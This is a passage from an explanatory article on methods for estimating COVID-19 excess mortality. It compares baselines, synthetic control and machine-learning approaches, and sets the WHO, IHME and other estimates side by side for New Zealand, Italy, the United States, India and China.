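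Chen and colleagues used the actual population, so they probably underestimated displacement in this sense. The effect is negligible where few people died of COVID-19, but it matters more in a country such as Bulgaria, where Chen and colleagues estimate 1,070 excess deaths per 100,000 people from 2020 to 2022. A baseline could avoid both problems by using actual migration and adding back the people killed by the pandemic, but this would require estimating how long they would otherwise have lived.

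### Three estimates for New Zealand

New Zealand is a hard test for any method because its excess mortality is close to zero. Plank, Senanayake and Lyon (2024) fitted a quasi-Poisson model to monthly deaths, using death and population figures by age. Using a 2014–2019 reference period, they estimated 1,040 excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, or 0.7% (95% interval −0.8% to 2.0%).

A December 2025 addendum to *Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2025) raised the estimate to 2,849 excess deaths, or 2.0%, with an interval from 0.5% to 3.3%. It used the same death data and computer code as before, and changed only the population estimates. The 2023 census had shown that New Zealand had 44,500 fewer people in mid-2023 than the statistical office had thought, a difference of 0.9%. The percentage correction was largest among people over 90, so it removed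 many expected deaths from the baseline. The previous census had also led to a correction, but mostly for people between 15 and 60, who have a much smaller effect on the baseline.

The revision moved the estimate by 1.3 percentage points, almost to the edge of the original interval. Neither interval allows for errors in the population figures. Plank and colleagues also recalculated the excess with seven reference periods.

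| Reference period | Excess deaths, 2020–2022 | Excess deaths, 2020–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | −1,124 | −316 |
| 2015–2019 | 428 | 2,118 |
| 2014–2019 | 899 | 2,849 |
| 2013–2019 | −202 | 1,168 |
| 2012–2019 | 703 | 2,532 |
| 2011–2019 | 1,732 | 4,073 |
| 2010–2019 | 1,214 | 3,298 |

The lowest and highest estimates differ by 2,856 deaths over three years and by 4,389 over four. The gap grew by more than half with the extra year, as expected when the baselines have slightly different slopes. A second method, which fits a straight line through age-standardised death rates, gave results similar to the first for each reference period, so the choice of reference period mattered much more than the choice of model.

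Subtracting the three-year totals from the four-year totals gives the excess for 2023 alone, which ranges from 808 to 2,341 deaths across the seven baselines. In the main estimate, 2023, the year furthest from the reference period, accounts for more than two thirds of the four-year excess.

Chen and colleagues found that New Zealand had 21 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than expected in 2020–2022 and 35 fewer in 2020–2024 (95% interval 16 to 53 fewer). Deaths were well below the baseline in 2020, above it in 2022 and below it again in 2024. For the four years that Plank and colleagues studied, Chen's annual figures add up to a deficit of 13 per 100,000, while Plank's revised estimate is an excess of about 55.

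Both methods account for age, so age adjustment doesn't explain the difference. Chen and colleagues used 2015–2019 as their reference period, and using those years lowers Plank and colleagues' excess to about 41 per 100,000. Population figures may explain much of the rest. The census revision alone raised Plank and colleagues' estimate by about 35 per 100,000. If Chen and colleagues used the figures from before the revision, their baseline included expected deaths among very old people who did not exist. Their deficit was by far the largest among people aged 85 and over, at 1,907 per 100,000 people of that age, which fits this explanation.

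Chen and colleagues' interval is also probably too narrow, because they resampled individual weeks as if the weeks were independent. When they allowed for correlation between successive weeks, their US estimate for 2024 changed from an excess of 3 deaths per 100,000 people to a deficit of 9, which is outside the original interval of −2 to 7.

Plank and colleagues warn that methods that ignore age tend to overestimate New Zealand's excess deaths, for the same reason as in the example of the invented country with the closed border. The census revision would raise those estimates further because it also lowers the total population.

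Bryant, Dunstan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating COVID-19 excess mortality during and after the pandemic*, argue that existing methods are unreliable for projections of more than one or two years. They adapted models that demographers use for long-term mortality forecasts and fitted the resulting Bayesian hierarchical model to 22 years of monthly New Zealand deaths by age and sex. The model estimates all the groups together, so estimates for groups with few deaths can draw on data from the others. It also allows both temporary and permanent shifts in the trend, which makes older data less likely to give the projection an outdated slope. The older data also show how much trends have changed in the past.

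Bryant and colleagues estimated excess deaths for each month from February 2020 to December 2025. They found relatively few, with considerable uncertainty, and their results suggest that mortality had returned to its pre-pandemic trend by 2025. Wide uncertainty is more believable over six years than the narrow ranges of models with a fixed trend. Bryant and colleagues cite their model's ability to capture the main features of earlier data as a reason to trust it, but Leger and colleagues' backtests showed that a close fit does not guarantee a good prediction. Six-year predictions are also hard to test, because even 22 years of data contain only three separate six-year periods.

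All three studies put New Zealand's excess far below that of most rich countries. For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimate an excess of 405 per 100,000 in the United States for 2020–2022. The evidence for a small excess in New Zealand through 2023 is somewhat better than the evidence for a deficit, because Plank and colleagues used the corrected population and found an excess with six of their seven reference periods.

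## Using other places as the comparison

All three New Zealand studies projected expected deaths from the country's own past deaths, so none could account for changes that would have happened after 2019 even without the pandemic, such as a run of mild winters. A similar place without the pandemic would have had the same winters, and its death count would have reflected them. Economists and epidemiologists often estimate the effect of a policy this way, using places that didn't adopt it to infer what would have happened without it in a place that did.

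### Difference-in-differences and synthetic control

Difference-in-differences rests on the assumption that two places would have changed by the same amount. Suppose an outbreak hits province A in March and April 2020 but spares province B. Deaths per 100,000 people in those two months are:

| Province | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (outbreak) | 250 | 400 | +150 |
| B (no outbreak) | 240 | 230 | −10 |

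The expected rate in A is its 2019 rate plus the change in B:

Expected rate in A = 250 + (230 − 240) = 240

The excess is 160 per 100,000, compared with 150 if the analyst had used A's 2019 rate as the baseline. The decline in B may come from mild influenza or warm weather that A shared, and the method accounts for these causes even if nobody measured them.

The two provinces can have different death rates, but the comparison works only if both rates would have changed by the same amount without the outbreak. Analysts can check whether the rates moved together in earlier years, but not whether they would have done so in 2020. The comparison also requires that the outbreak did not reach Province B at all. If undetected infections had killed 20 people per 100,000 there, its 2020 rate would be 250, the expected rate in A would be 260, and the estimated excess in A would drop to 140.

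Synthetic control replaces province B with a weighted average of several places. The analyst looks for weights that make the average follow A closely before the outbreak, then keeps the same weights afterwards:

Expected deaths in A = w₁ × deaths in place 1 + w₂ × deaths in place 2 + …

The weights are zero or positive and add up to 1. This method needs unaffected places too, and it assumes that a mixture that matched A before the outbreak would have continued to match it had the outbreak not happened. A close match over many years makes this assumption more believable than a match over a few weeks does.

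Several pandemic studies use the names "difference-in-differences" and "synthetic control" for projections from a place's own past rather than comparisons with other places. Ciminelli and Garcia-Mandicó's difference-in-differences study of 4,100 northern Italian municipalities, cited in *Local mortality estimates during the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, compared deaths in 2020 with deaths in 2016. *Occupational differences in COVID-19 incidence, severity, and mortality in the United Kingdom* describes a study by Vandoros that used an earlier period as the control for England and Wales. Vandoros found 968 more weekly deaths not registered as COVID-19 than expected. The synthetic control in *Estimating COVID-19 mortality in Italy early in the COVID-19 pandemic* is an average of earlier Italian years, weighted to match the first weeks of 2020.

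### Why a pandemic leaves few comparison places

COVID-19 reached almost every country within months, and life changed even where the virus was rare. Italy's first wave was concentrated in the north, but the government locked down the whole country on 9 March 2020, as *Variation in excess all-cause mortality by age, sex, and province* recounts. *Was there a COVID-19 harvesting effect in Northern Italy?* reports that road deaths from January to September fell by 1,788 nationwide, or 26.3%. It calls both methods "ill-suited" because hardly any municipality had escaped both the virus and the containment measures.

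A southern Italian town with a lockdown but no virus represents Y(response only) in the potential-outcome notation used earlier. Comparing it with Bergamo gives the deaths that the virus added, which differs from the pandemic's net effect if the lockdown changed the number of deaths. These two figures were probably close in spring 2020. *Estimating COVID-19 mortality in Italy early in the COVID-19 pandemic* found no drop in deaths after 9 March in regions with little infection, so the south was a reasonable comparison for the first wave.

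Southern Italy was a poor comparison for the north over 2020 as a whole. *Excess Mortality in Italy During the COVID-19 Pandemic* compares deaths in 2020 with the 2015–2019 average and finds 74,295 more in the north, an increase of 24.6%, and 16,328 more in the south, an increase of 7.7%. If an analyst assumed that, without the pandemic, northern deaths would have risen by the same percentage as southern deaths did, the expected number for the north would rise from 301,886 to about 325,100, and the excess would fall by almost a third, to about 51,100. Part of that reduction would be justified, because ageing also raised deaths in the south above the five-year average. The rest would come from treating southern COVID-19 deaths as normal.

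Comparing with a country that kept the virus out can cause the opposite error. New Zealand had fewer deaths than expected in 2020 because influenza almost disappeared. If an analyst used it as the comparison for a European country, the European baseline would include that drop, making expected deaths too low and excess deaths too high.

Comparisons between countries are better suited to questions about policy. *Two Burning Questions on COVID-19* (2020) uses a method related to synthetic control to predict each country's daily deaths under three levels of restriction on movement. In the examples shown, including Sweden, India and the United States, the predictions for the level the country had adopted closely matched recorded deaths. This doesn't test the predictions for the other two levels, because no one could observe deaths under those levels in the same country. The comparison countries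 also had the virus, so no weighting of them could show how many people would have died without a pandemic.

### Piacenza before the first official case

Comparing places works best when the virus has reached one of them and nobody has reacted yet. Northern Italy was in that situation until 21 February 2020, when doctors detected the first official cluster. In *When did coronavirus arrive in Europe?*, Cerqua and Di Stefano (2021) asked whether the virus had been killing people in Piacenza before that date. Local media in the city of 104,000 had reported many pneumonia cases around the new year.

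Researchers compared Piacenza with a weighted average of 32 northern Italian municipalities of roughly similar size, using a variant of synthetic control. They chose the weights so that the average matched Piacenza's cumulative deaths per 10,000 inhabitants from 1 to 20 January, as well as its population, age structure, earlier mortality and employment. This "synthetic Piacenza" combined eight municipalities, including Monza, Rimini, Trento and Cremona. Its death rate stayed close to the real city's until the end of January, after which deaths in Piacenza rose faster. By 21 February the gap was 2.45 deaths per 10,000, or about 25 people.

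To see whether chance could explain the gap, Cerqua and Di Stefano ran a placebo test. They pretended that the virus had arrived in each of the other 32 municipalities on 21 January and measured how much worse the match became after that date. The match worsened most in Piacenza. If all 33 municipalities were equally likely to rank first, Piacenza would have a 1 in 33 chance, or 3%, of doing so. Changing the start date, the comparison municipalities, the predictors or the weighting method gave gaps between 2.03 and 2.99.

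This is fairly good evidence that something unusual raised deaths in Piacenza, but weaker evidence that it was COVID-19. A city of this size has roughly 115 deaths in 32 winter days, so the Poisson standard deviation is about 11 and the gap is only a little over twice that. A local influenza outbreak would look the same in the data. Cerqua and Di Stefano chose nearby municipalities partly because they share influenza seasons, which makes a local outbreak a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. The gap could also be too small, because Cremona's province was among the worst hit in March. If the virus was already killing people there in February, those deaths raised the baseline for Piacenza.

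### The machine learning control method

Once the virus and the lockdown had reached all of Italy, some of the same researchers turned to the machine learning control method. In this method, a model uses data from the years before the pandemic to predict what would have happened in each place without it, and researchers use that prediction instead of a control group.

*Local mortality estimates during the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* applies the method to all 7,904 Italian municipalities. It uses 16 predictors, including age structure, air pollution, nearby hospitals and the number of deaths from 1 January to 20 February of the same year. The procedure has four steps:

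1. Take the data for 2015–2018 and assign 80% of the municipalities to a training set and 20% to a test set. All years of a municipality go into the same set, because its deaths in 2016 and 2018 are too similar for one to be a fair test of a model trained on the other.
2. Fit several algorithms to the training set and check their predictions on the test set.
3. Predict deaths in 2019 for every municipality and compare them with the recorded deaths.
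4. Fit the algorithms again to 2015–2019, predict deaths in 2020, and subtract the predictions from the recorded deaths.

The researchers tried LASSO, a linear regression that drops weak predictors, and two algorithms that combine many decision trees. For 21 February to 31 March 2019, LASSO reduced the mean squared error by 17.8% compared with a plain average of 2015–2018. Ordinary linear regression with the same data reduced it by 17.1%, so almost all of the improvement came from having predictors rather than from machine learning. In the 146 municipalities with at least 50,000 inhabitants, the four-year average was competitive, and for the period up to 30 September it had the lowest squared error.

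Even the best predictions are rough for a single municipality. LASSO's mean absolute error was 8.1 deaths per 10,000 inhabitants, while the average municipality had 14.9 deaths per 10,000 in those weeks. Most Italian municipalities are small, so a few deaths more or less change their rates considerably.

These chance errors largely cancel in a regional total. The researchers estimated 23,603 excess deaths in northern Italy by 31 March 2020, more than twice the 11,011 official COVID-19 deaths. Italian institutions had reached similar figures using simple averages of earlier years. The method is therefore more useful for mapping local differences than for estimating the total.

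The model also treats deaths up to 20 February 2020 as unaffected by the pandemic. If Cerqua and Di Stefano are right, COVID-19 had already caused some of those deaths in Piacenza, which would make the city's expected number of deaths slightly too high.

### When the effects spread to other places

Hospitals without enough intensive care beds sent patients to neighbouring areas, which may have raised mortality in the hospitals that received them. Economists call this kind of effect a spillover. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini, 2026) compares how two families of methods handle spillovers. Control-based methods, such as difference-in-differences, estimate the missing outcome using data from untreated places, while forecast-based methods, such as the machine learning control method, use each place's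 own past.

A control-based method needs places that no spillover has reached, and the analyst has to know which ones they are. A forecast-based method doesn't need such places, so it can estimate the total effect even when spillovers reach everywhere, provided that the earlier patterns would have continued without the pandemic. But it can't separate the effect of a town's own outbreak from that of its neighbours' outbreaks, because the data from before the pandemic contain neither. If a town took in patients from neighbouring towns, for example, its excess deaths include both effects.

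Celli and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data for 3,109 US counties. Treatment raised the outcome by 5 units in 200 randomly chosen counties, and each treated county added a spillover of 1.2 units to every county on its border. The average effect over all counties was 0.77 units. In one version, the analyst wrongly assumed that spillovers reach only counties whose centres are within 30 km of a treated county's centre. As a result, the comparison group, which was meant to be free of spillovers, included 826 of the 928 untreated counties that received them.

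| Method | Bias, spillovers known | Bias, 30 km assumption | Standard deviation, 30 km assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 0.00 | −0.41 | 0.01 |
| Machine learning control method | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Straight line through each county's past | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.63 |

Under the wrong assumption, difference-in-differences missed more than half of the effect, while the forecasts had almost no bias. But the forecasts varied so much between simulations that their typical error, which combines bias and random variation, was larger, at about 0.55 and 0.63 compared with 0.41 for difference-in-differences. The simulated data include random shocks that hit all counties in the same period. Difference-in-differences removes these shocks because they also affect the comparison counties. Forecasting cannot predict them, and averaging over thousands of counties does not cancel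 them out.

An unusual influenza season is a shock of this kind, so a good comparison group would be valuable if one existed. In another version of the simulation, spillovers reached every county, which ruled out difference-in-differences. The COVID-19 pandemic resembles this case, so analysts have to project from past data and accept the larger random errors.

### The United States at other countries' death rates

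Another comparison between places also produces a number called excess deaths, but it answers a different question. Bor, Stokes and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Americans*, calculated how many people would have died in the United States if it had had the average death rates of 21 other rich countries:

Expected US deaths = sum over ages of (average rate in the other countries × US population at that age)

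The average gives more weight to countries with more people.

| Year | Recorded US deaths | Expected at other countries' rates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,854,820 | 2,232,286 | 622,534 |
| 2020 | 3,383,724 | 2,374,258 | 1,009,467 |
| 2021 | 3,455,604 | 2,365,501 | 1,090,103 |

The counterfactual is a United States as healthy as other rich countries, which also had COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. The difference between actual deaths and deaths in this counterfactual was already more than 600,000 in 2019, before the pandemic. *The Covid-19 pandemic and the expansion of the mortality gap* points out that researchers used "excess deaths" in this sense long before 2020. Readers therefore have to check which expected number a figure refers to.

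Bor and colleagues object that baselines built on earlier US death rates treat those rates as normal and hide a disadvantage that has grown since the 1980s. This is a good reason to publish both figures. But measuring the pandemic's effect requires a baseline for the United States as it was, including its deaths from drug overdoses and heart disease.

The table gives a difference-in-differences estimate. From 2019 to 2020, recorded deaths rose by about 529,000 and expected deaths by 142,000, a difference of 387,000. This is well below Our World in Data's estimate of roughly 480,000 US excess deaths for 2020, because the comparison countries had a pandemic too. The 387,000 measures how much worse the United States did than its peers, and it slightly overstates even that, because the gap between recorded and expected deaths was already widening before the pandemic. The updated series in *Excess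 US Deaths Before, During, and After the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Bor, Raquib and colleagues, 2025) shows the gap growing by about 25,000 deaths a year between 2010 and 2019. By 2023 the gap was down to 705,331, in line with the 2014–2019 trend.

The two meanings of excess deaths can give very different figures for the same group. Deaths among Hispanic Americans rose by 44% in 2020, from 212,387 to 305,697, but Bor, Stokes and colleagues count only 67,778 of that year's deaths as excess, because Hispanic Americans' mortality had been slightly below that of the other countries in 2019. Deaths among white Americans rose by only 14%, but their excess over the other countries was 635,342, and most of that gap had existed before the pandemic.

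In the latest version, *Causes of Excess Deaths in the US Compared With Other High-Income Countries*, Bor, Raquib and colleagues (2026) break the gap down by cause of death. COVID-19 accounted for 19% of the gap in 2020, 23% in 2021 and 10% in 2022. The United States recorded 186,551 COVID-19 deaths in 2022 but would have had 93,260 at the other countries' rates, so about half count as excess. Circulatory diseases made up 40% of the gap that year.

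The choice of countries affects the result, much as the choice of reference period affects an ordinary baseline. For 2000, the 2025 series gives 354,987 excess deaths, while an earlier study based on the five largest Western European countries found 226,165. The 2026 version uses 17 countries instead of 21 and gives 905,159 for 2022, compared with 820,396 in the 2025 series. The two versions almost agree for 2019 and 2020, so leaving out the four small countries probably matters little. The difference for 2022 is more likely due to the 2026 version filling in missing data for Germany, Italy, Japan and Belgium in 2021 or 2022.

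## Global totals when many deaths are unrecorded

The rich countries that Bor and colleagues compared register nearly all their deaths. Worldwide, registries recorded only about 60% of deaths in 2015–2019, according to *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* (2025), a study from IHME. Where registration is incomplete, analysts have to estimate the actual deaths as well as the expected ones.

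When WHO first estimated excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, 84 of its 194 member states had no usable death data for those years. Another 73 had national monthly counts for the whole period, 27 had them for part of it, and 10 had only annual totals or counts from some regions. Knutson and colleagues had data from 52 of the 53 countries in WHO's European region, but from only 6 of the 47 in its African region.

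### Monthly baselines from annual deaths

For 94 countries, WHO had only annual deaths from before the pandemic, usually for 2000–2019. Where a country had no historical counts, WHO used its own earlier estimates, so the baseline is a projection of estimates. Knutson and colleagues extended the annual figures to 2020 and 2021 with a spline, then used temperature to divide each year's expected deaths among the months:

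Share of deaths in month m = exp(β × temperature in month m) / sum of exp(β × temperature) over all 12 months

β was estimated from countries with monthly data. If β is −0.01, a month that is 10 °C colder has about 10% more deaths. A country with 120,000 expected deaths a year, six months at 10 °C and six at 20 °C would then have about 10,500 expected deaths in each cold month and 9,500 in each warm one.

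The shares always add up to 1, so temperature affects the timing of expected deaths but not their total for the year. The method is probably least accurate in tropical countries, where temperature hardly changes and deaths may rise and fall with rainfall or malaria instead.

### Predicting deaths that nobody counted

To estimate how many people actually died in a country without counts, WHO multiplied the expected deaths by a predicted ratio θ:

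Total deaths = expected deaths × θ

A θ of 1.12 means 12% more deaths than expected. Knutson and colleagues estimated how θ depends on a country's circumstances, using countries with monthly counts:

log θ = constant + effects of monthly predictors + effects of fixed predictors + random variation

The monthly predictors were the reported COVID-19 death rate, the share of tests that were positive, the strictness of containment measures, and temperature. Their effects could change from month to month and differ between high-income and other countries. The fixed predictors were earlier rates of diabetes and cardiovascular disease. Knutson and colleagues left out HIV rates and the shares of old and young people because countries without death counts often had values rarely seen in countries with death counts.

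This makes the excess less sensitive to a country's own baseline. With 100,000 expected deaths and a θ of 1.12, the excess is 12,000. If the baseline were 1% higher, predicted total deaths would rise too, and the excess would be 12,120. In a country that had counted 112,000 deaths, the same change would lower the excess from 12,000 to 11,000.

Baseline errors in countries with counts can still affect the estimates for other countries through θ. If all those baselines were 1% too low, θ would be about 1.13 instead of 1.12, and the estimated excess in the country without counts would be about 13,100.

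Knutson and colleagues tested the model by leaving out one country at a time and predicting its deaths from the rest. The 95% intervals contained 91.6% of the recorded counts, and predictions were typically off by 10% of total deaths. In a country where the pandemic raised deaths by 10%, an error of that size is about as large as the excess. Such errors partly cancel in a global total. But the test could use only countries with recorded counts. Knutson and colleagues advise "extreme caution" about the African estimates, which rely mostly on data from other regions.

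Msemburi and colleagues defend the high African total by pointing to countries on the continent that have data. WHO's estimate for its African region is eight times the number of reported COVID-19 deaths. In countries with counts, the ratio ranges from about 1 in Tunisia and 2.6 in South Africa to 12 in Egypt and more than 20 in Algeria. A ratio of eight is therefore possible, but such a wide range is little help in estimating the ratio for any particular country without counts.

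### Scaling up from part of India

India had no national count, but up to 17 of its 36 states and union territories had monthly figures. Some came from official reports, others from journalists who had filed right-to-information requests. WHO assumed that these states' share of national deaths stayed the same as before the pandemic. If they accounted for 60% of deaths before the pandemic and recorded 600,000 in one month, the national estimate for that month would be 600,000 / 0.6 = 1,000,000.

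The result depends heavily on that share. Suppose the expected number of deaths in India that month was 750,000, which gives an excess of 250,000. If the pandemic had hit the reporting states harder and raised their share to 65%, the true total would be about 923,000 and the excess about 173,000.

WHO estimated 4.74 million excess deaths in India for 2020 and 2021, with a 95% interval from 3.31 to 6.45 million. For the last three months of 2021, only Tamil Nadu had data. Its counts looked too high to represent the country, so Knutson and colleagues extrapolated from the earlier months instead.

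### Models that predict the excess directly

For countries without death counts, IHME and *The Economist* predict the excess death rate directly instead of estimating total deaths, so they need no expected number for those countries. Their baselines still affect the predictions, because the models are fitted to excess deaths in places that have counts.

Wang, Paulson and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, describe IHME's original method. They had weekly or monthly deaths for 74 countries and territories and for 266 smaller areas. From these they estimated how the excess rate depends on 15 predictors, including the share of people with antibodies against the virus and an index of healthcare quality. The regression predicts

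log(excess deaths / population)

Only positive numbers have a logarithm, so this model cannot predict fewer deaths than expected. IHME reports negative excesses only for places with death counts. Knutson and colleagues, who designed WHO's competing method and so are not neutral judges, suspect that the logarithm also pushes estimates near zero upward.

*The Economist* feeds more than 100 indicators into its gradient-boosting model, which can predict a negative excess. Its developer produced uncertainty ranges by refitting the model to 200 resampled versions of the data. Knutson and colleagues know of no proof that this works for gradient boosting, and point out that the ranges omit uncertainty in the baseline. They consider IHME's ranges too narrow, partly because IHME did not allow for uncertainty in its choice of predictors.

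### Why the totals differ

The table gives the main estimates in millions. The last one covers twice as many years as the others, so it is not a correction of them.

| Estimate | Published | Period | Excess deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, first estimate | May 2022 | 2020–2021 | 14.9 | 13.3 to 16.6 |
| WHO, revised | December 2022 | 2020–2021 | 14.83 | 13.23 to 16.58 |
| IHME, original | 2022 | 2020–2021 | 18.2 | 17.1 to 19.6 |
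| *The Economist*, as cited by Wang and colleagues | 2022 | 1 January 2020 to 27 December 2021 | 18.0 | 12.9 to 21.0 |
| IHME, revised | 2024 | 2020–2021 | 15.9 | given only by year |
| WHO, latest | May 2026 | 2020–2023 | 22.1 | none given |

Missing death counts cause most of the uncertainty WHO reports in its excess-death figures for 2020 and 2021. About a third of the estimated excess comes from modelling rather than observed deaths. The uncertainty interval for India alone is 3.1 million deaths wide, nearly as wide as the 3.4 million for the whole world. The interval for the United States, which has complete counts, is 91,000 deaths wide.

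These intervals understate how wrong the baseline could be, as WHO's error for Germany showed. WHO's figures imply about 113 million expected deaths worldwide over the two years. If the baseline were 1% too low everywhere, it would add 1.1 million deaths to the excess estimate, or about 8% of the total.

IHME's original total was 3.4 million higher than WHO's revised one. WHO's estimates for India and Indonesia were higher than IHME's, so the gap grows to 4.3 million without those two countries. Both groups estimated 1.07 million excess deaths for Russia. For the United States, WHO estimated 932,000 and IHME 1.13 million, a difference of about 3% of expected deaths. Most of that difference probably comes from the baseline, though IHME also replaced the latest, incomplete weeks of 2021 with predictions.

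Similar baseline differences in other countries with death counts would explain part of the global gap. Knutson and colleagues noticed that IHME's totals for Europe and the Americas were relatively high, even though most deaths there were recorded. The rest of the gap must come largely from predictions for places without counts. Neither share can be calculated exactly from the published totals, because the groups used different baselines, data and prediction models.

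IHME later lowered its estimate by 2.3 million. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries* gives 5.89 million excess deaths for 2020 (5.48 to 6.44 million) and 9.97 million for 2021 (9.26 to 10.9 million). The new two-year total lies within WHO's interval, but the groups still disagree about 2020. WHO's revised estimate for that year was 4.47 million (3.91 to 5.07 million), and the two intervals do not overlap.

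In its 2025 round, IHME changed its approach again by including the COVID-19 death rate as one of five predictors in a single model of all deaths. It still used baselines to find COVID-19 deaths that doctors had recorded under other causes. *Burden of 292 causes of death and life expectancy decomposition in Iran* describes two baselines, a straight line through 2015–2019 and a global model of death rates without COVID-19.

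### WHO's total for 2020 to 2023

WHO (2026) estimates that there were 10.4 million excess deaths in 2021 and 3.3 million in 2023. For 2020, its summary gives only a percentage, 6.2% above expected deaths. The approximate figures in the table are derived from these numbers and the total, assuming that expected deaths rose by about 1% from 2020 to 2021, as in WHO's earlier estimates.

| Year | WHO, December 2022 | WHO, May 2026 |
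|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.47 million (8.0%) | about 3.6 million (6.2%) |
| 2021 | 10.36 million (18.3%) | 10.4 million (17.9%) |
| 2022 | not covered | about 4.8 million |
| 2023 | not covered | 3.3 million |

WHO therefore seems to have lowered its estimate for 2020 and 2021 combined from 14.8 million to about 14.0 million. The excess for 2021 barely changed, but the percentages imply that expected deaths for that year rose from about 56.6 million to 58.1 million, so WHO must have raised its estimate of total deaths by a similar amount.

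Neither the summary nor WHO's press release, *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026), gives an uncertainty interval or describes the method. Down To Earth's magazine article *COVID-19* (2026) mentions an improved methodology but doesn't explain it. The new total may reflect the revision that WHO had planned after its 2024 consultations. WHO also stated in 2025 that it removes deaths from other crises, such as wars and extreme weather, but Knutson and colleagues had not done this. Without a published method, readers can't tell how much each change contributed or whether WHO still uses splines.

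The baseline matters most for 2023, when the excess was smallest and 2019 was four years earlier. WHO estimates that 61 million people died that year. Subtracting the 3.3 million excess deaths leaves a baseline of about 57.7 million expected deaths. If the projected trend had been 0.5 percentage points a year too low since 2019, the baseline would be 2% too low and the excess estimate about 1.2 million too high.

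Estimated total deaths are uncertain too. IHME estimates that 60.1 million people died in 2023, 0.9 million fewer than WHO's estimate. Subtracting WHO's expected deaths from IHME's total would reduce the excess for 2023 to 2.4 million.

WHO reports about nine additional excess deaths for every reported COVID-19 death in 2023, up from nearly one in 2020. It attributes the later increase largely to reduced testing, which is plausible because many countries had stopped testing widely by then. But a baseline that was too low by 1.2 million deaths would by itself raise the ratio from about five to nine.

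### China after zero-COVID

On 7 December 2022, China ended its zero-COVID policy of lockdowns, mass testing and quarantine. About 90% of the population caught the virus within weeks. Officials confirmed roughly 81,000 COVID-19 deaths in hospitals by the end of January, but China released no national death registrations from which to calculate excess deaths.

Fung, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID*, reviewed seven studies of the wave that followed the policy's end. Four estimated national or near-national excess deaths, with results from 0.71 to 1.87 million. Huang, Li and Yin inferred deaths from online searches about funerals and mourning, while Jha and colleagues asked a representative sample of people about deaths in their families.

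| | Huang, Li and Yin | Jha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2022 to February 2023 | December 2022 and January 2023 |
| Estimated deaths | 2.91 million | 2.70 million |
| Expected deaths | 2.20 million | 1.35 million |
| Excess deaths | 0.71 million | 1.35 million |

Fung and colleagues attribute Huang's lower excess to the higher number of expected deaths. The arithmetic is correct, but most of the difference in expected deaths arises because Huang's period is 90 days and Jha's is 62. Huang's baseline is 24,410 deaths a day, and Jha's works out at about 21,800. Over 62 days, Huang's baseline would give 1.51 million expected deaths, only 0.16 million more than Jha's.

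With Huang's daily baseline, Jha's estimate of excess deaths would fall from 1.35 to 1.19 million. The baseline therefore explains about a quarter of the gap between the two studies' estimates. The rest comes from the difference in their estimates of total deaths. If February deaths matched Huang's expected level, for example, Huang's method implies 2.23 million deaths in December and January, compared with Jha's 2.70 million.

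Changing only the baseline in Huang's own figures gives a cleaner comparison, because the deaths and the 90 days stay the same. Using 2018–2019 as the reference period, Huang, Li and Yin found 1.48 million fewer deaths than expected between January 2020 and November 2022, or about 1,400 fewer a day. If the baseline is instead the average for that zero-COVID period, expected deaths for the 90 days fall to about 2.07 million and the excess rises from 0.71 to 0.84 million, an increase of 18%.

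A baseline from the years before 2020 estimates how many deaths China would have had without a pandemic. A baseline from 2020 to 2022 estimates how many it would have had if strict controls had continued to keep the virus mostly out, so the excess over it measures the effect of ending that policy. Jha and colleagues used years from both periods, so their baseline mixes the two counterfactuals.

The estimates also depend on whether a study adjusts for the season. Raphson and Lipsitch compared the wave only with earlier Decembers and Januaries, and estimated 917,000 excess deaths among city dwellers, with an interval from 425,000 to 1.45 million. The other three national studies did not adjust for the season. If more people normally die in winter in China, their baselines were too low and their excess estimates too high.

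The baseline mattered much less in the two places in Shanghai where researchers had official death records. One town of 66,703 people registered 317 deaths in two months, when 125 were expected. Raising the expected number by 10% would lower the excess only from 192 to about 180. But a town and a district in one rich city are a poor basis for a national figure, and better baselines cannot replace the missing records in the rest of the country.
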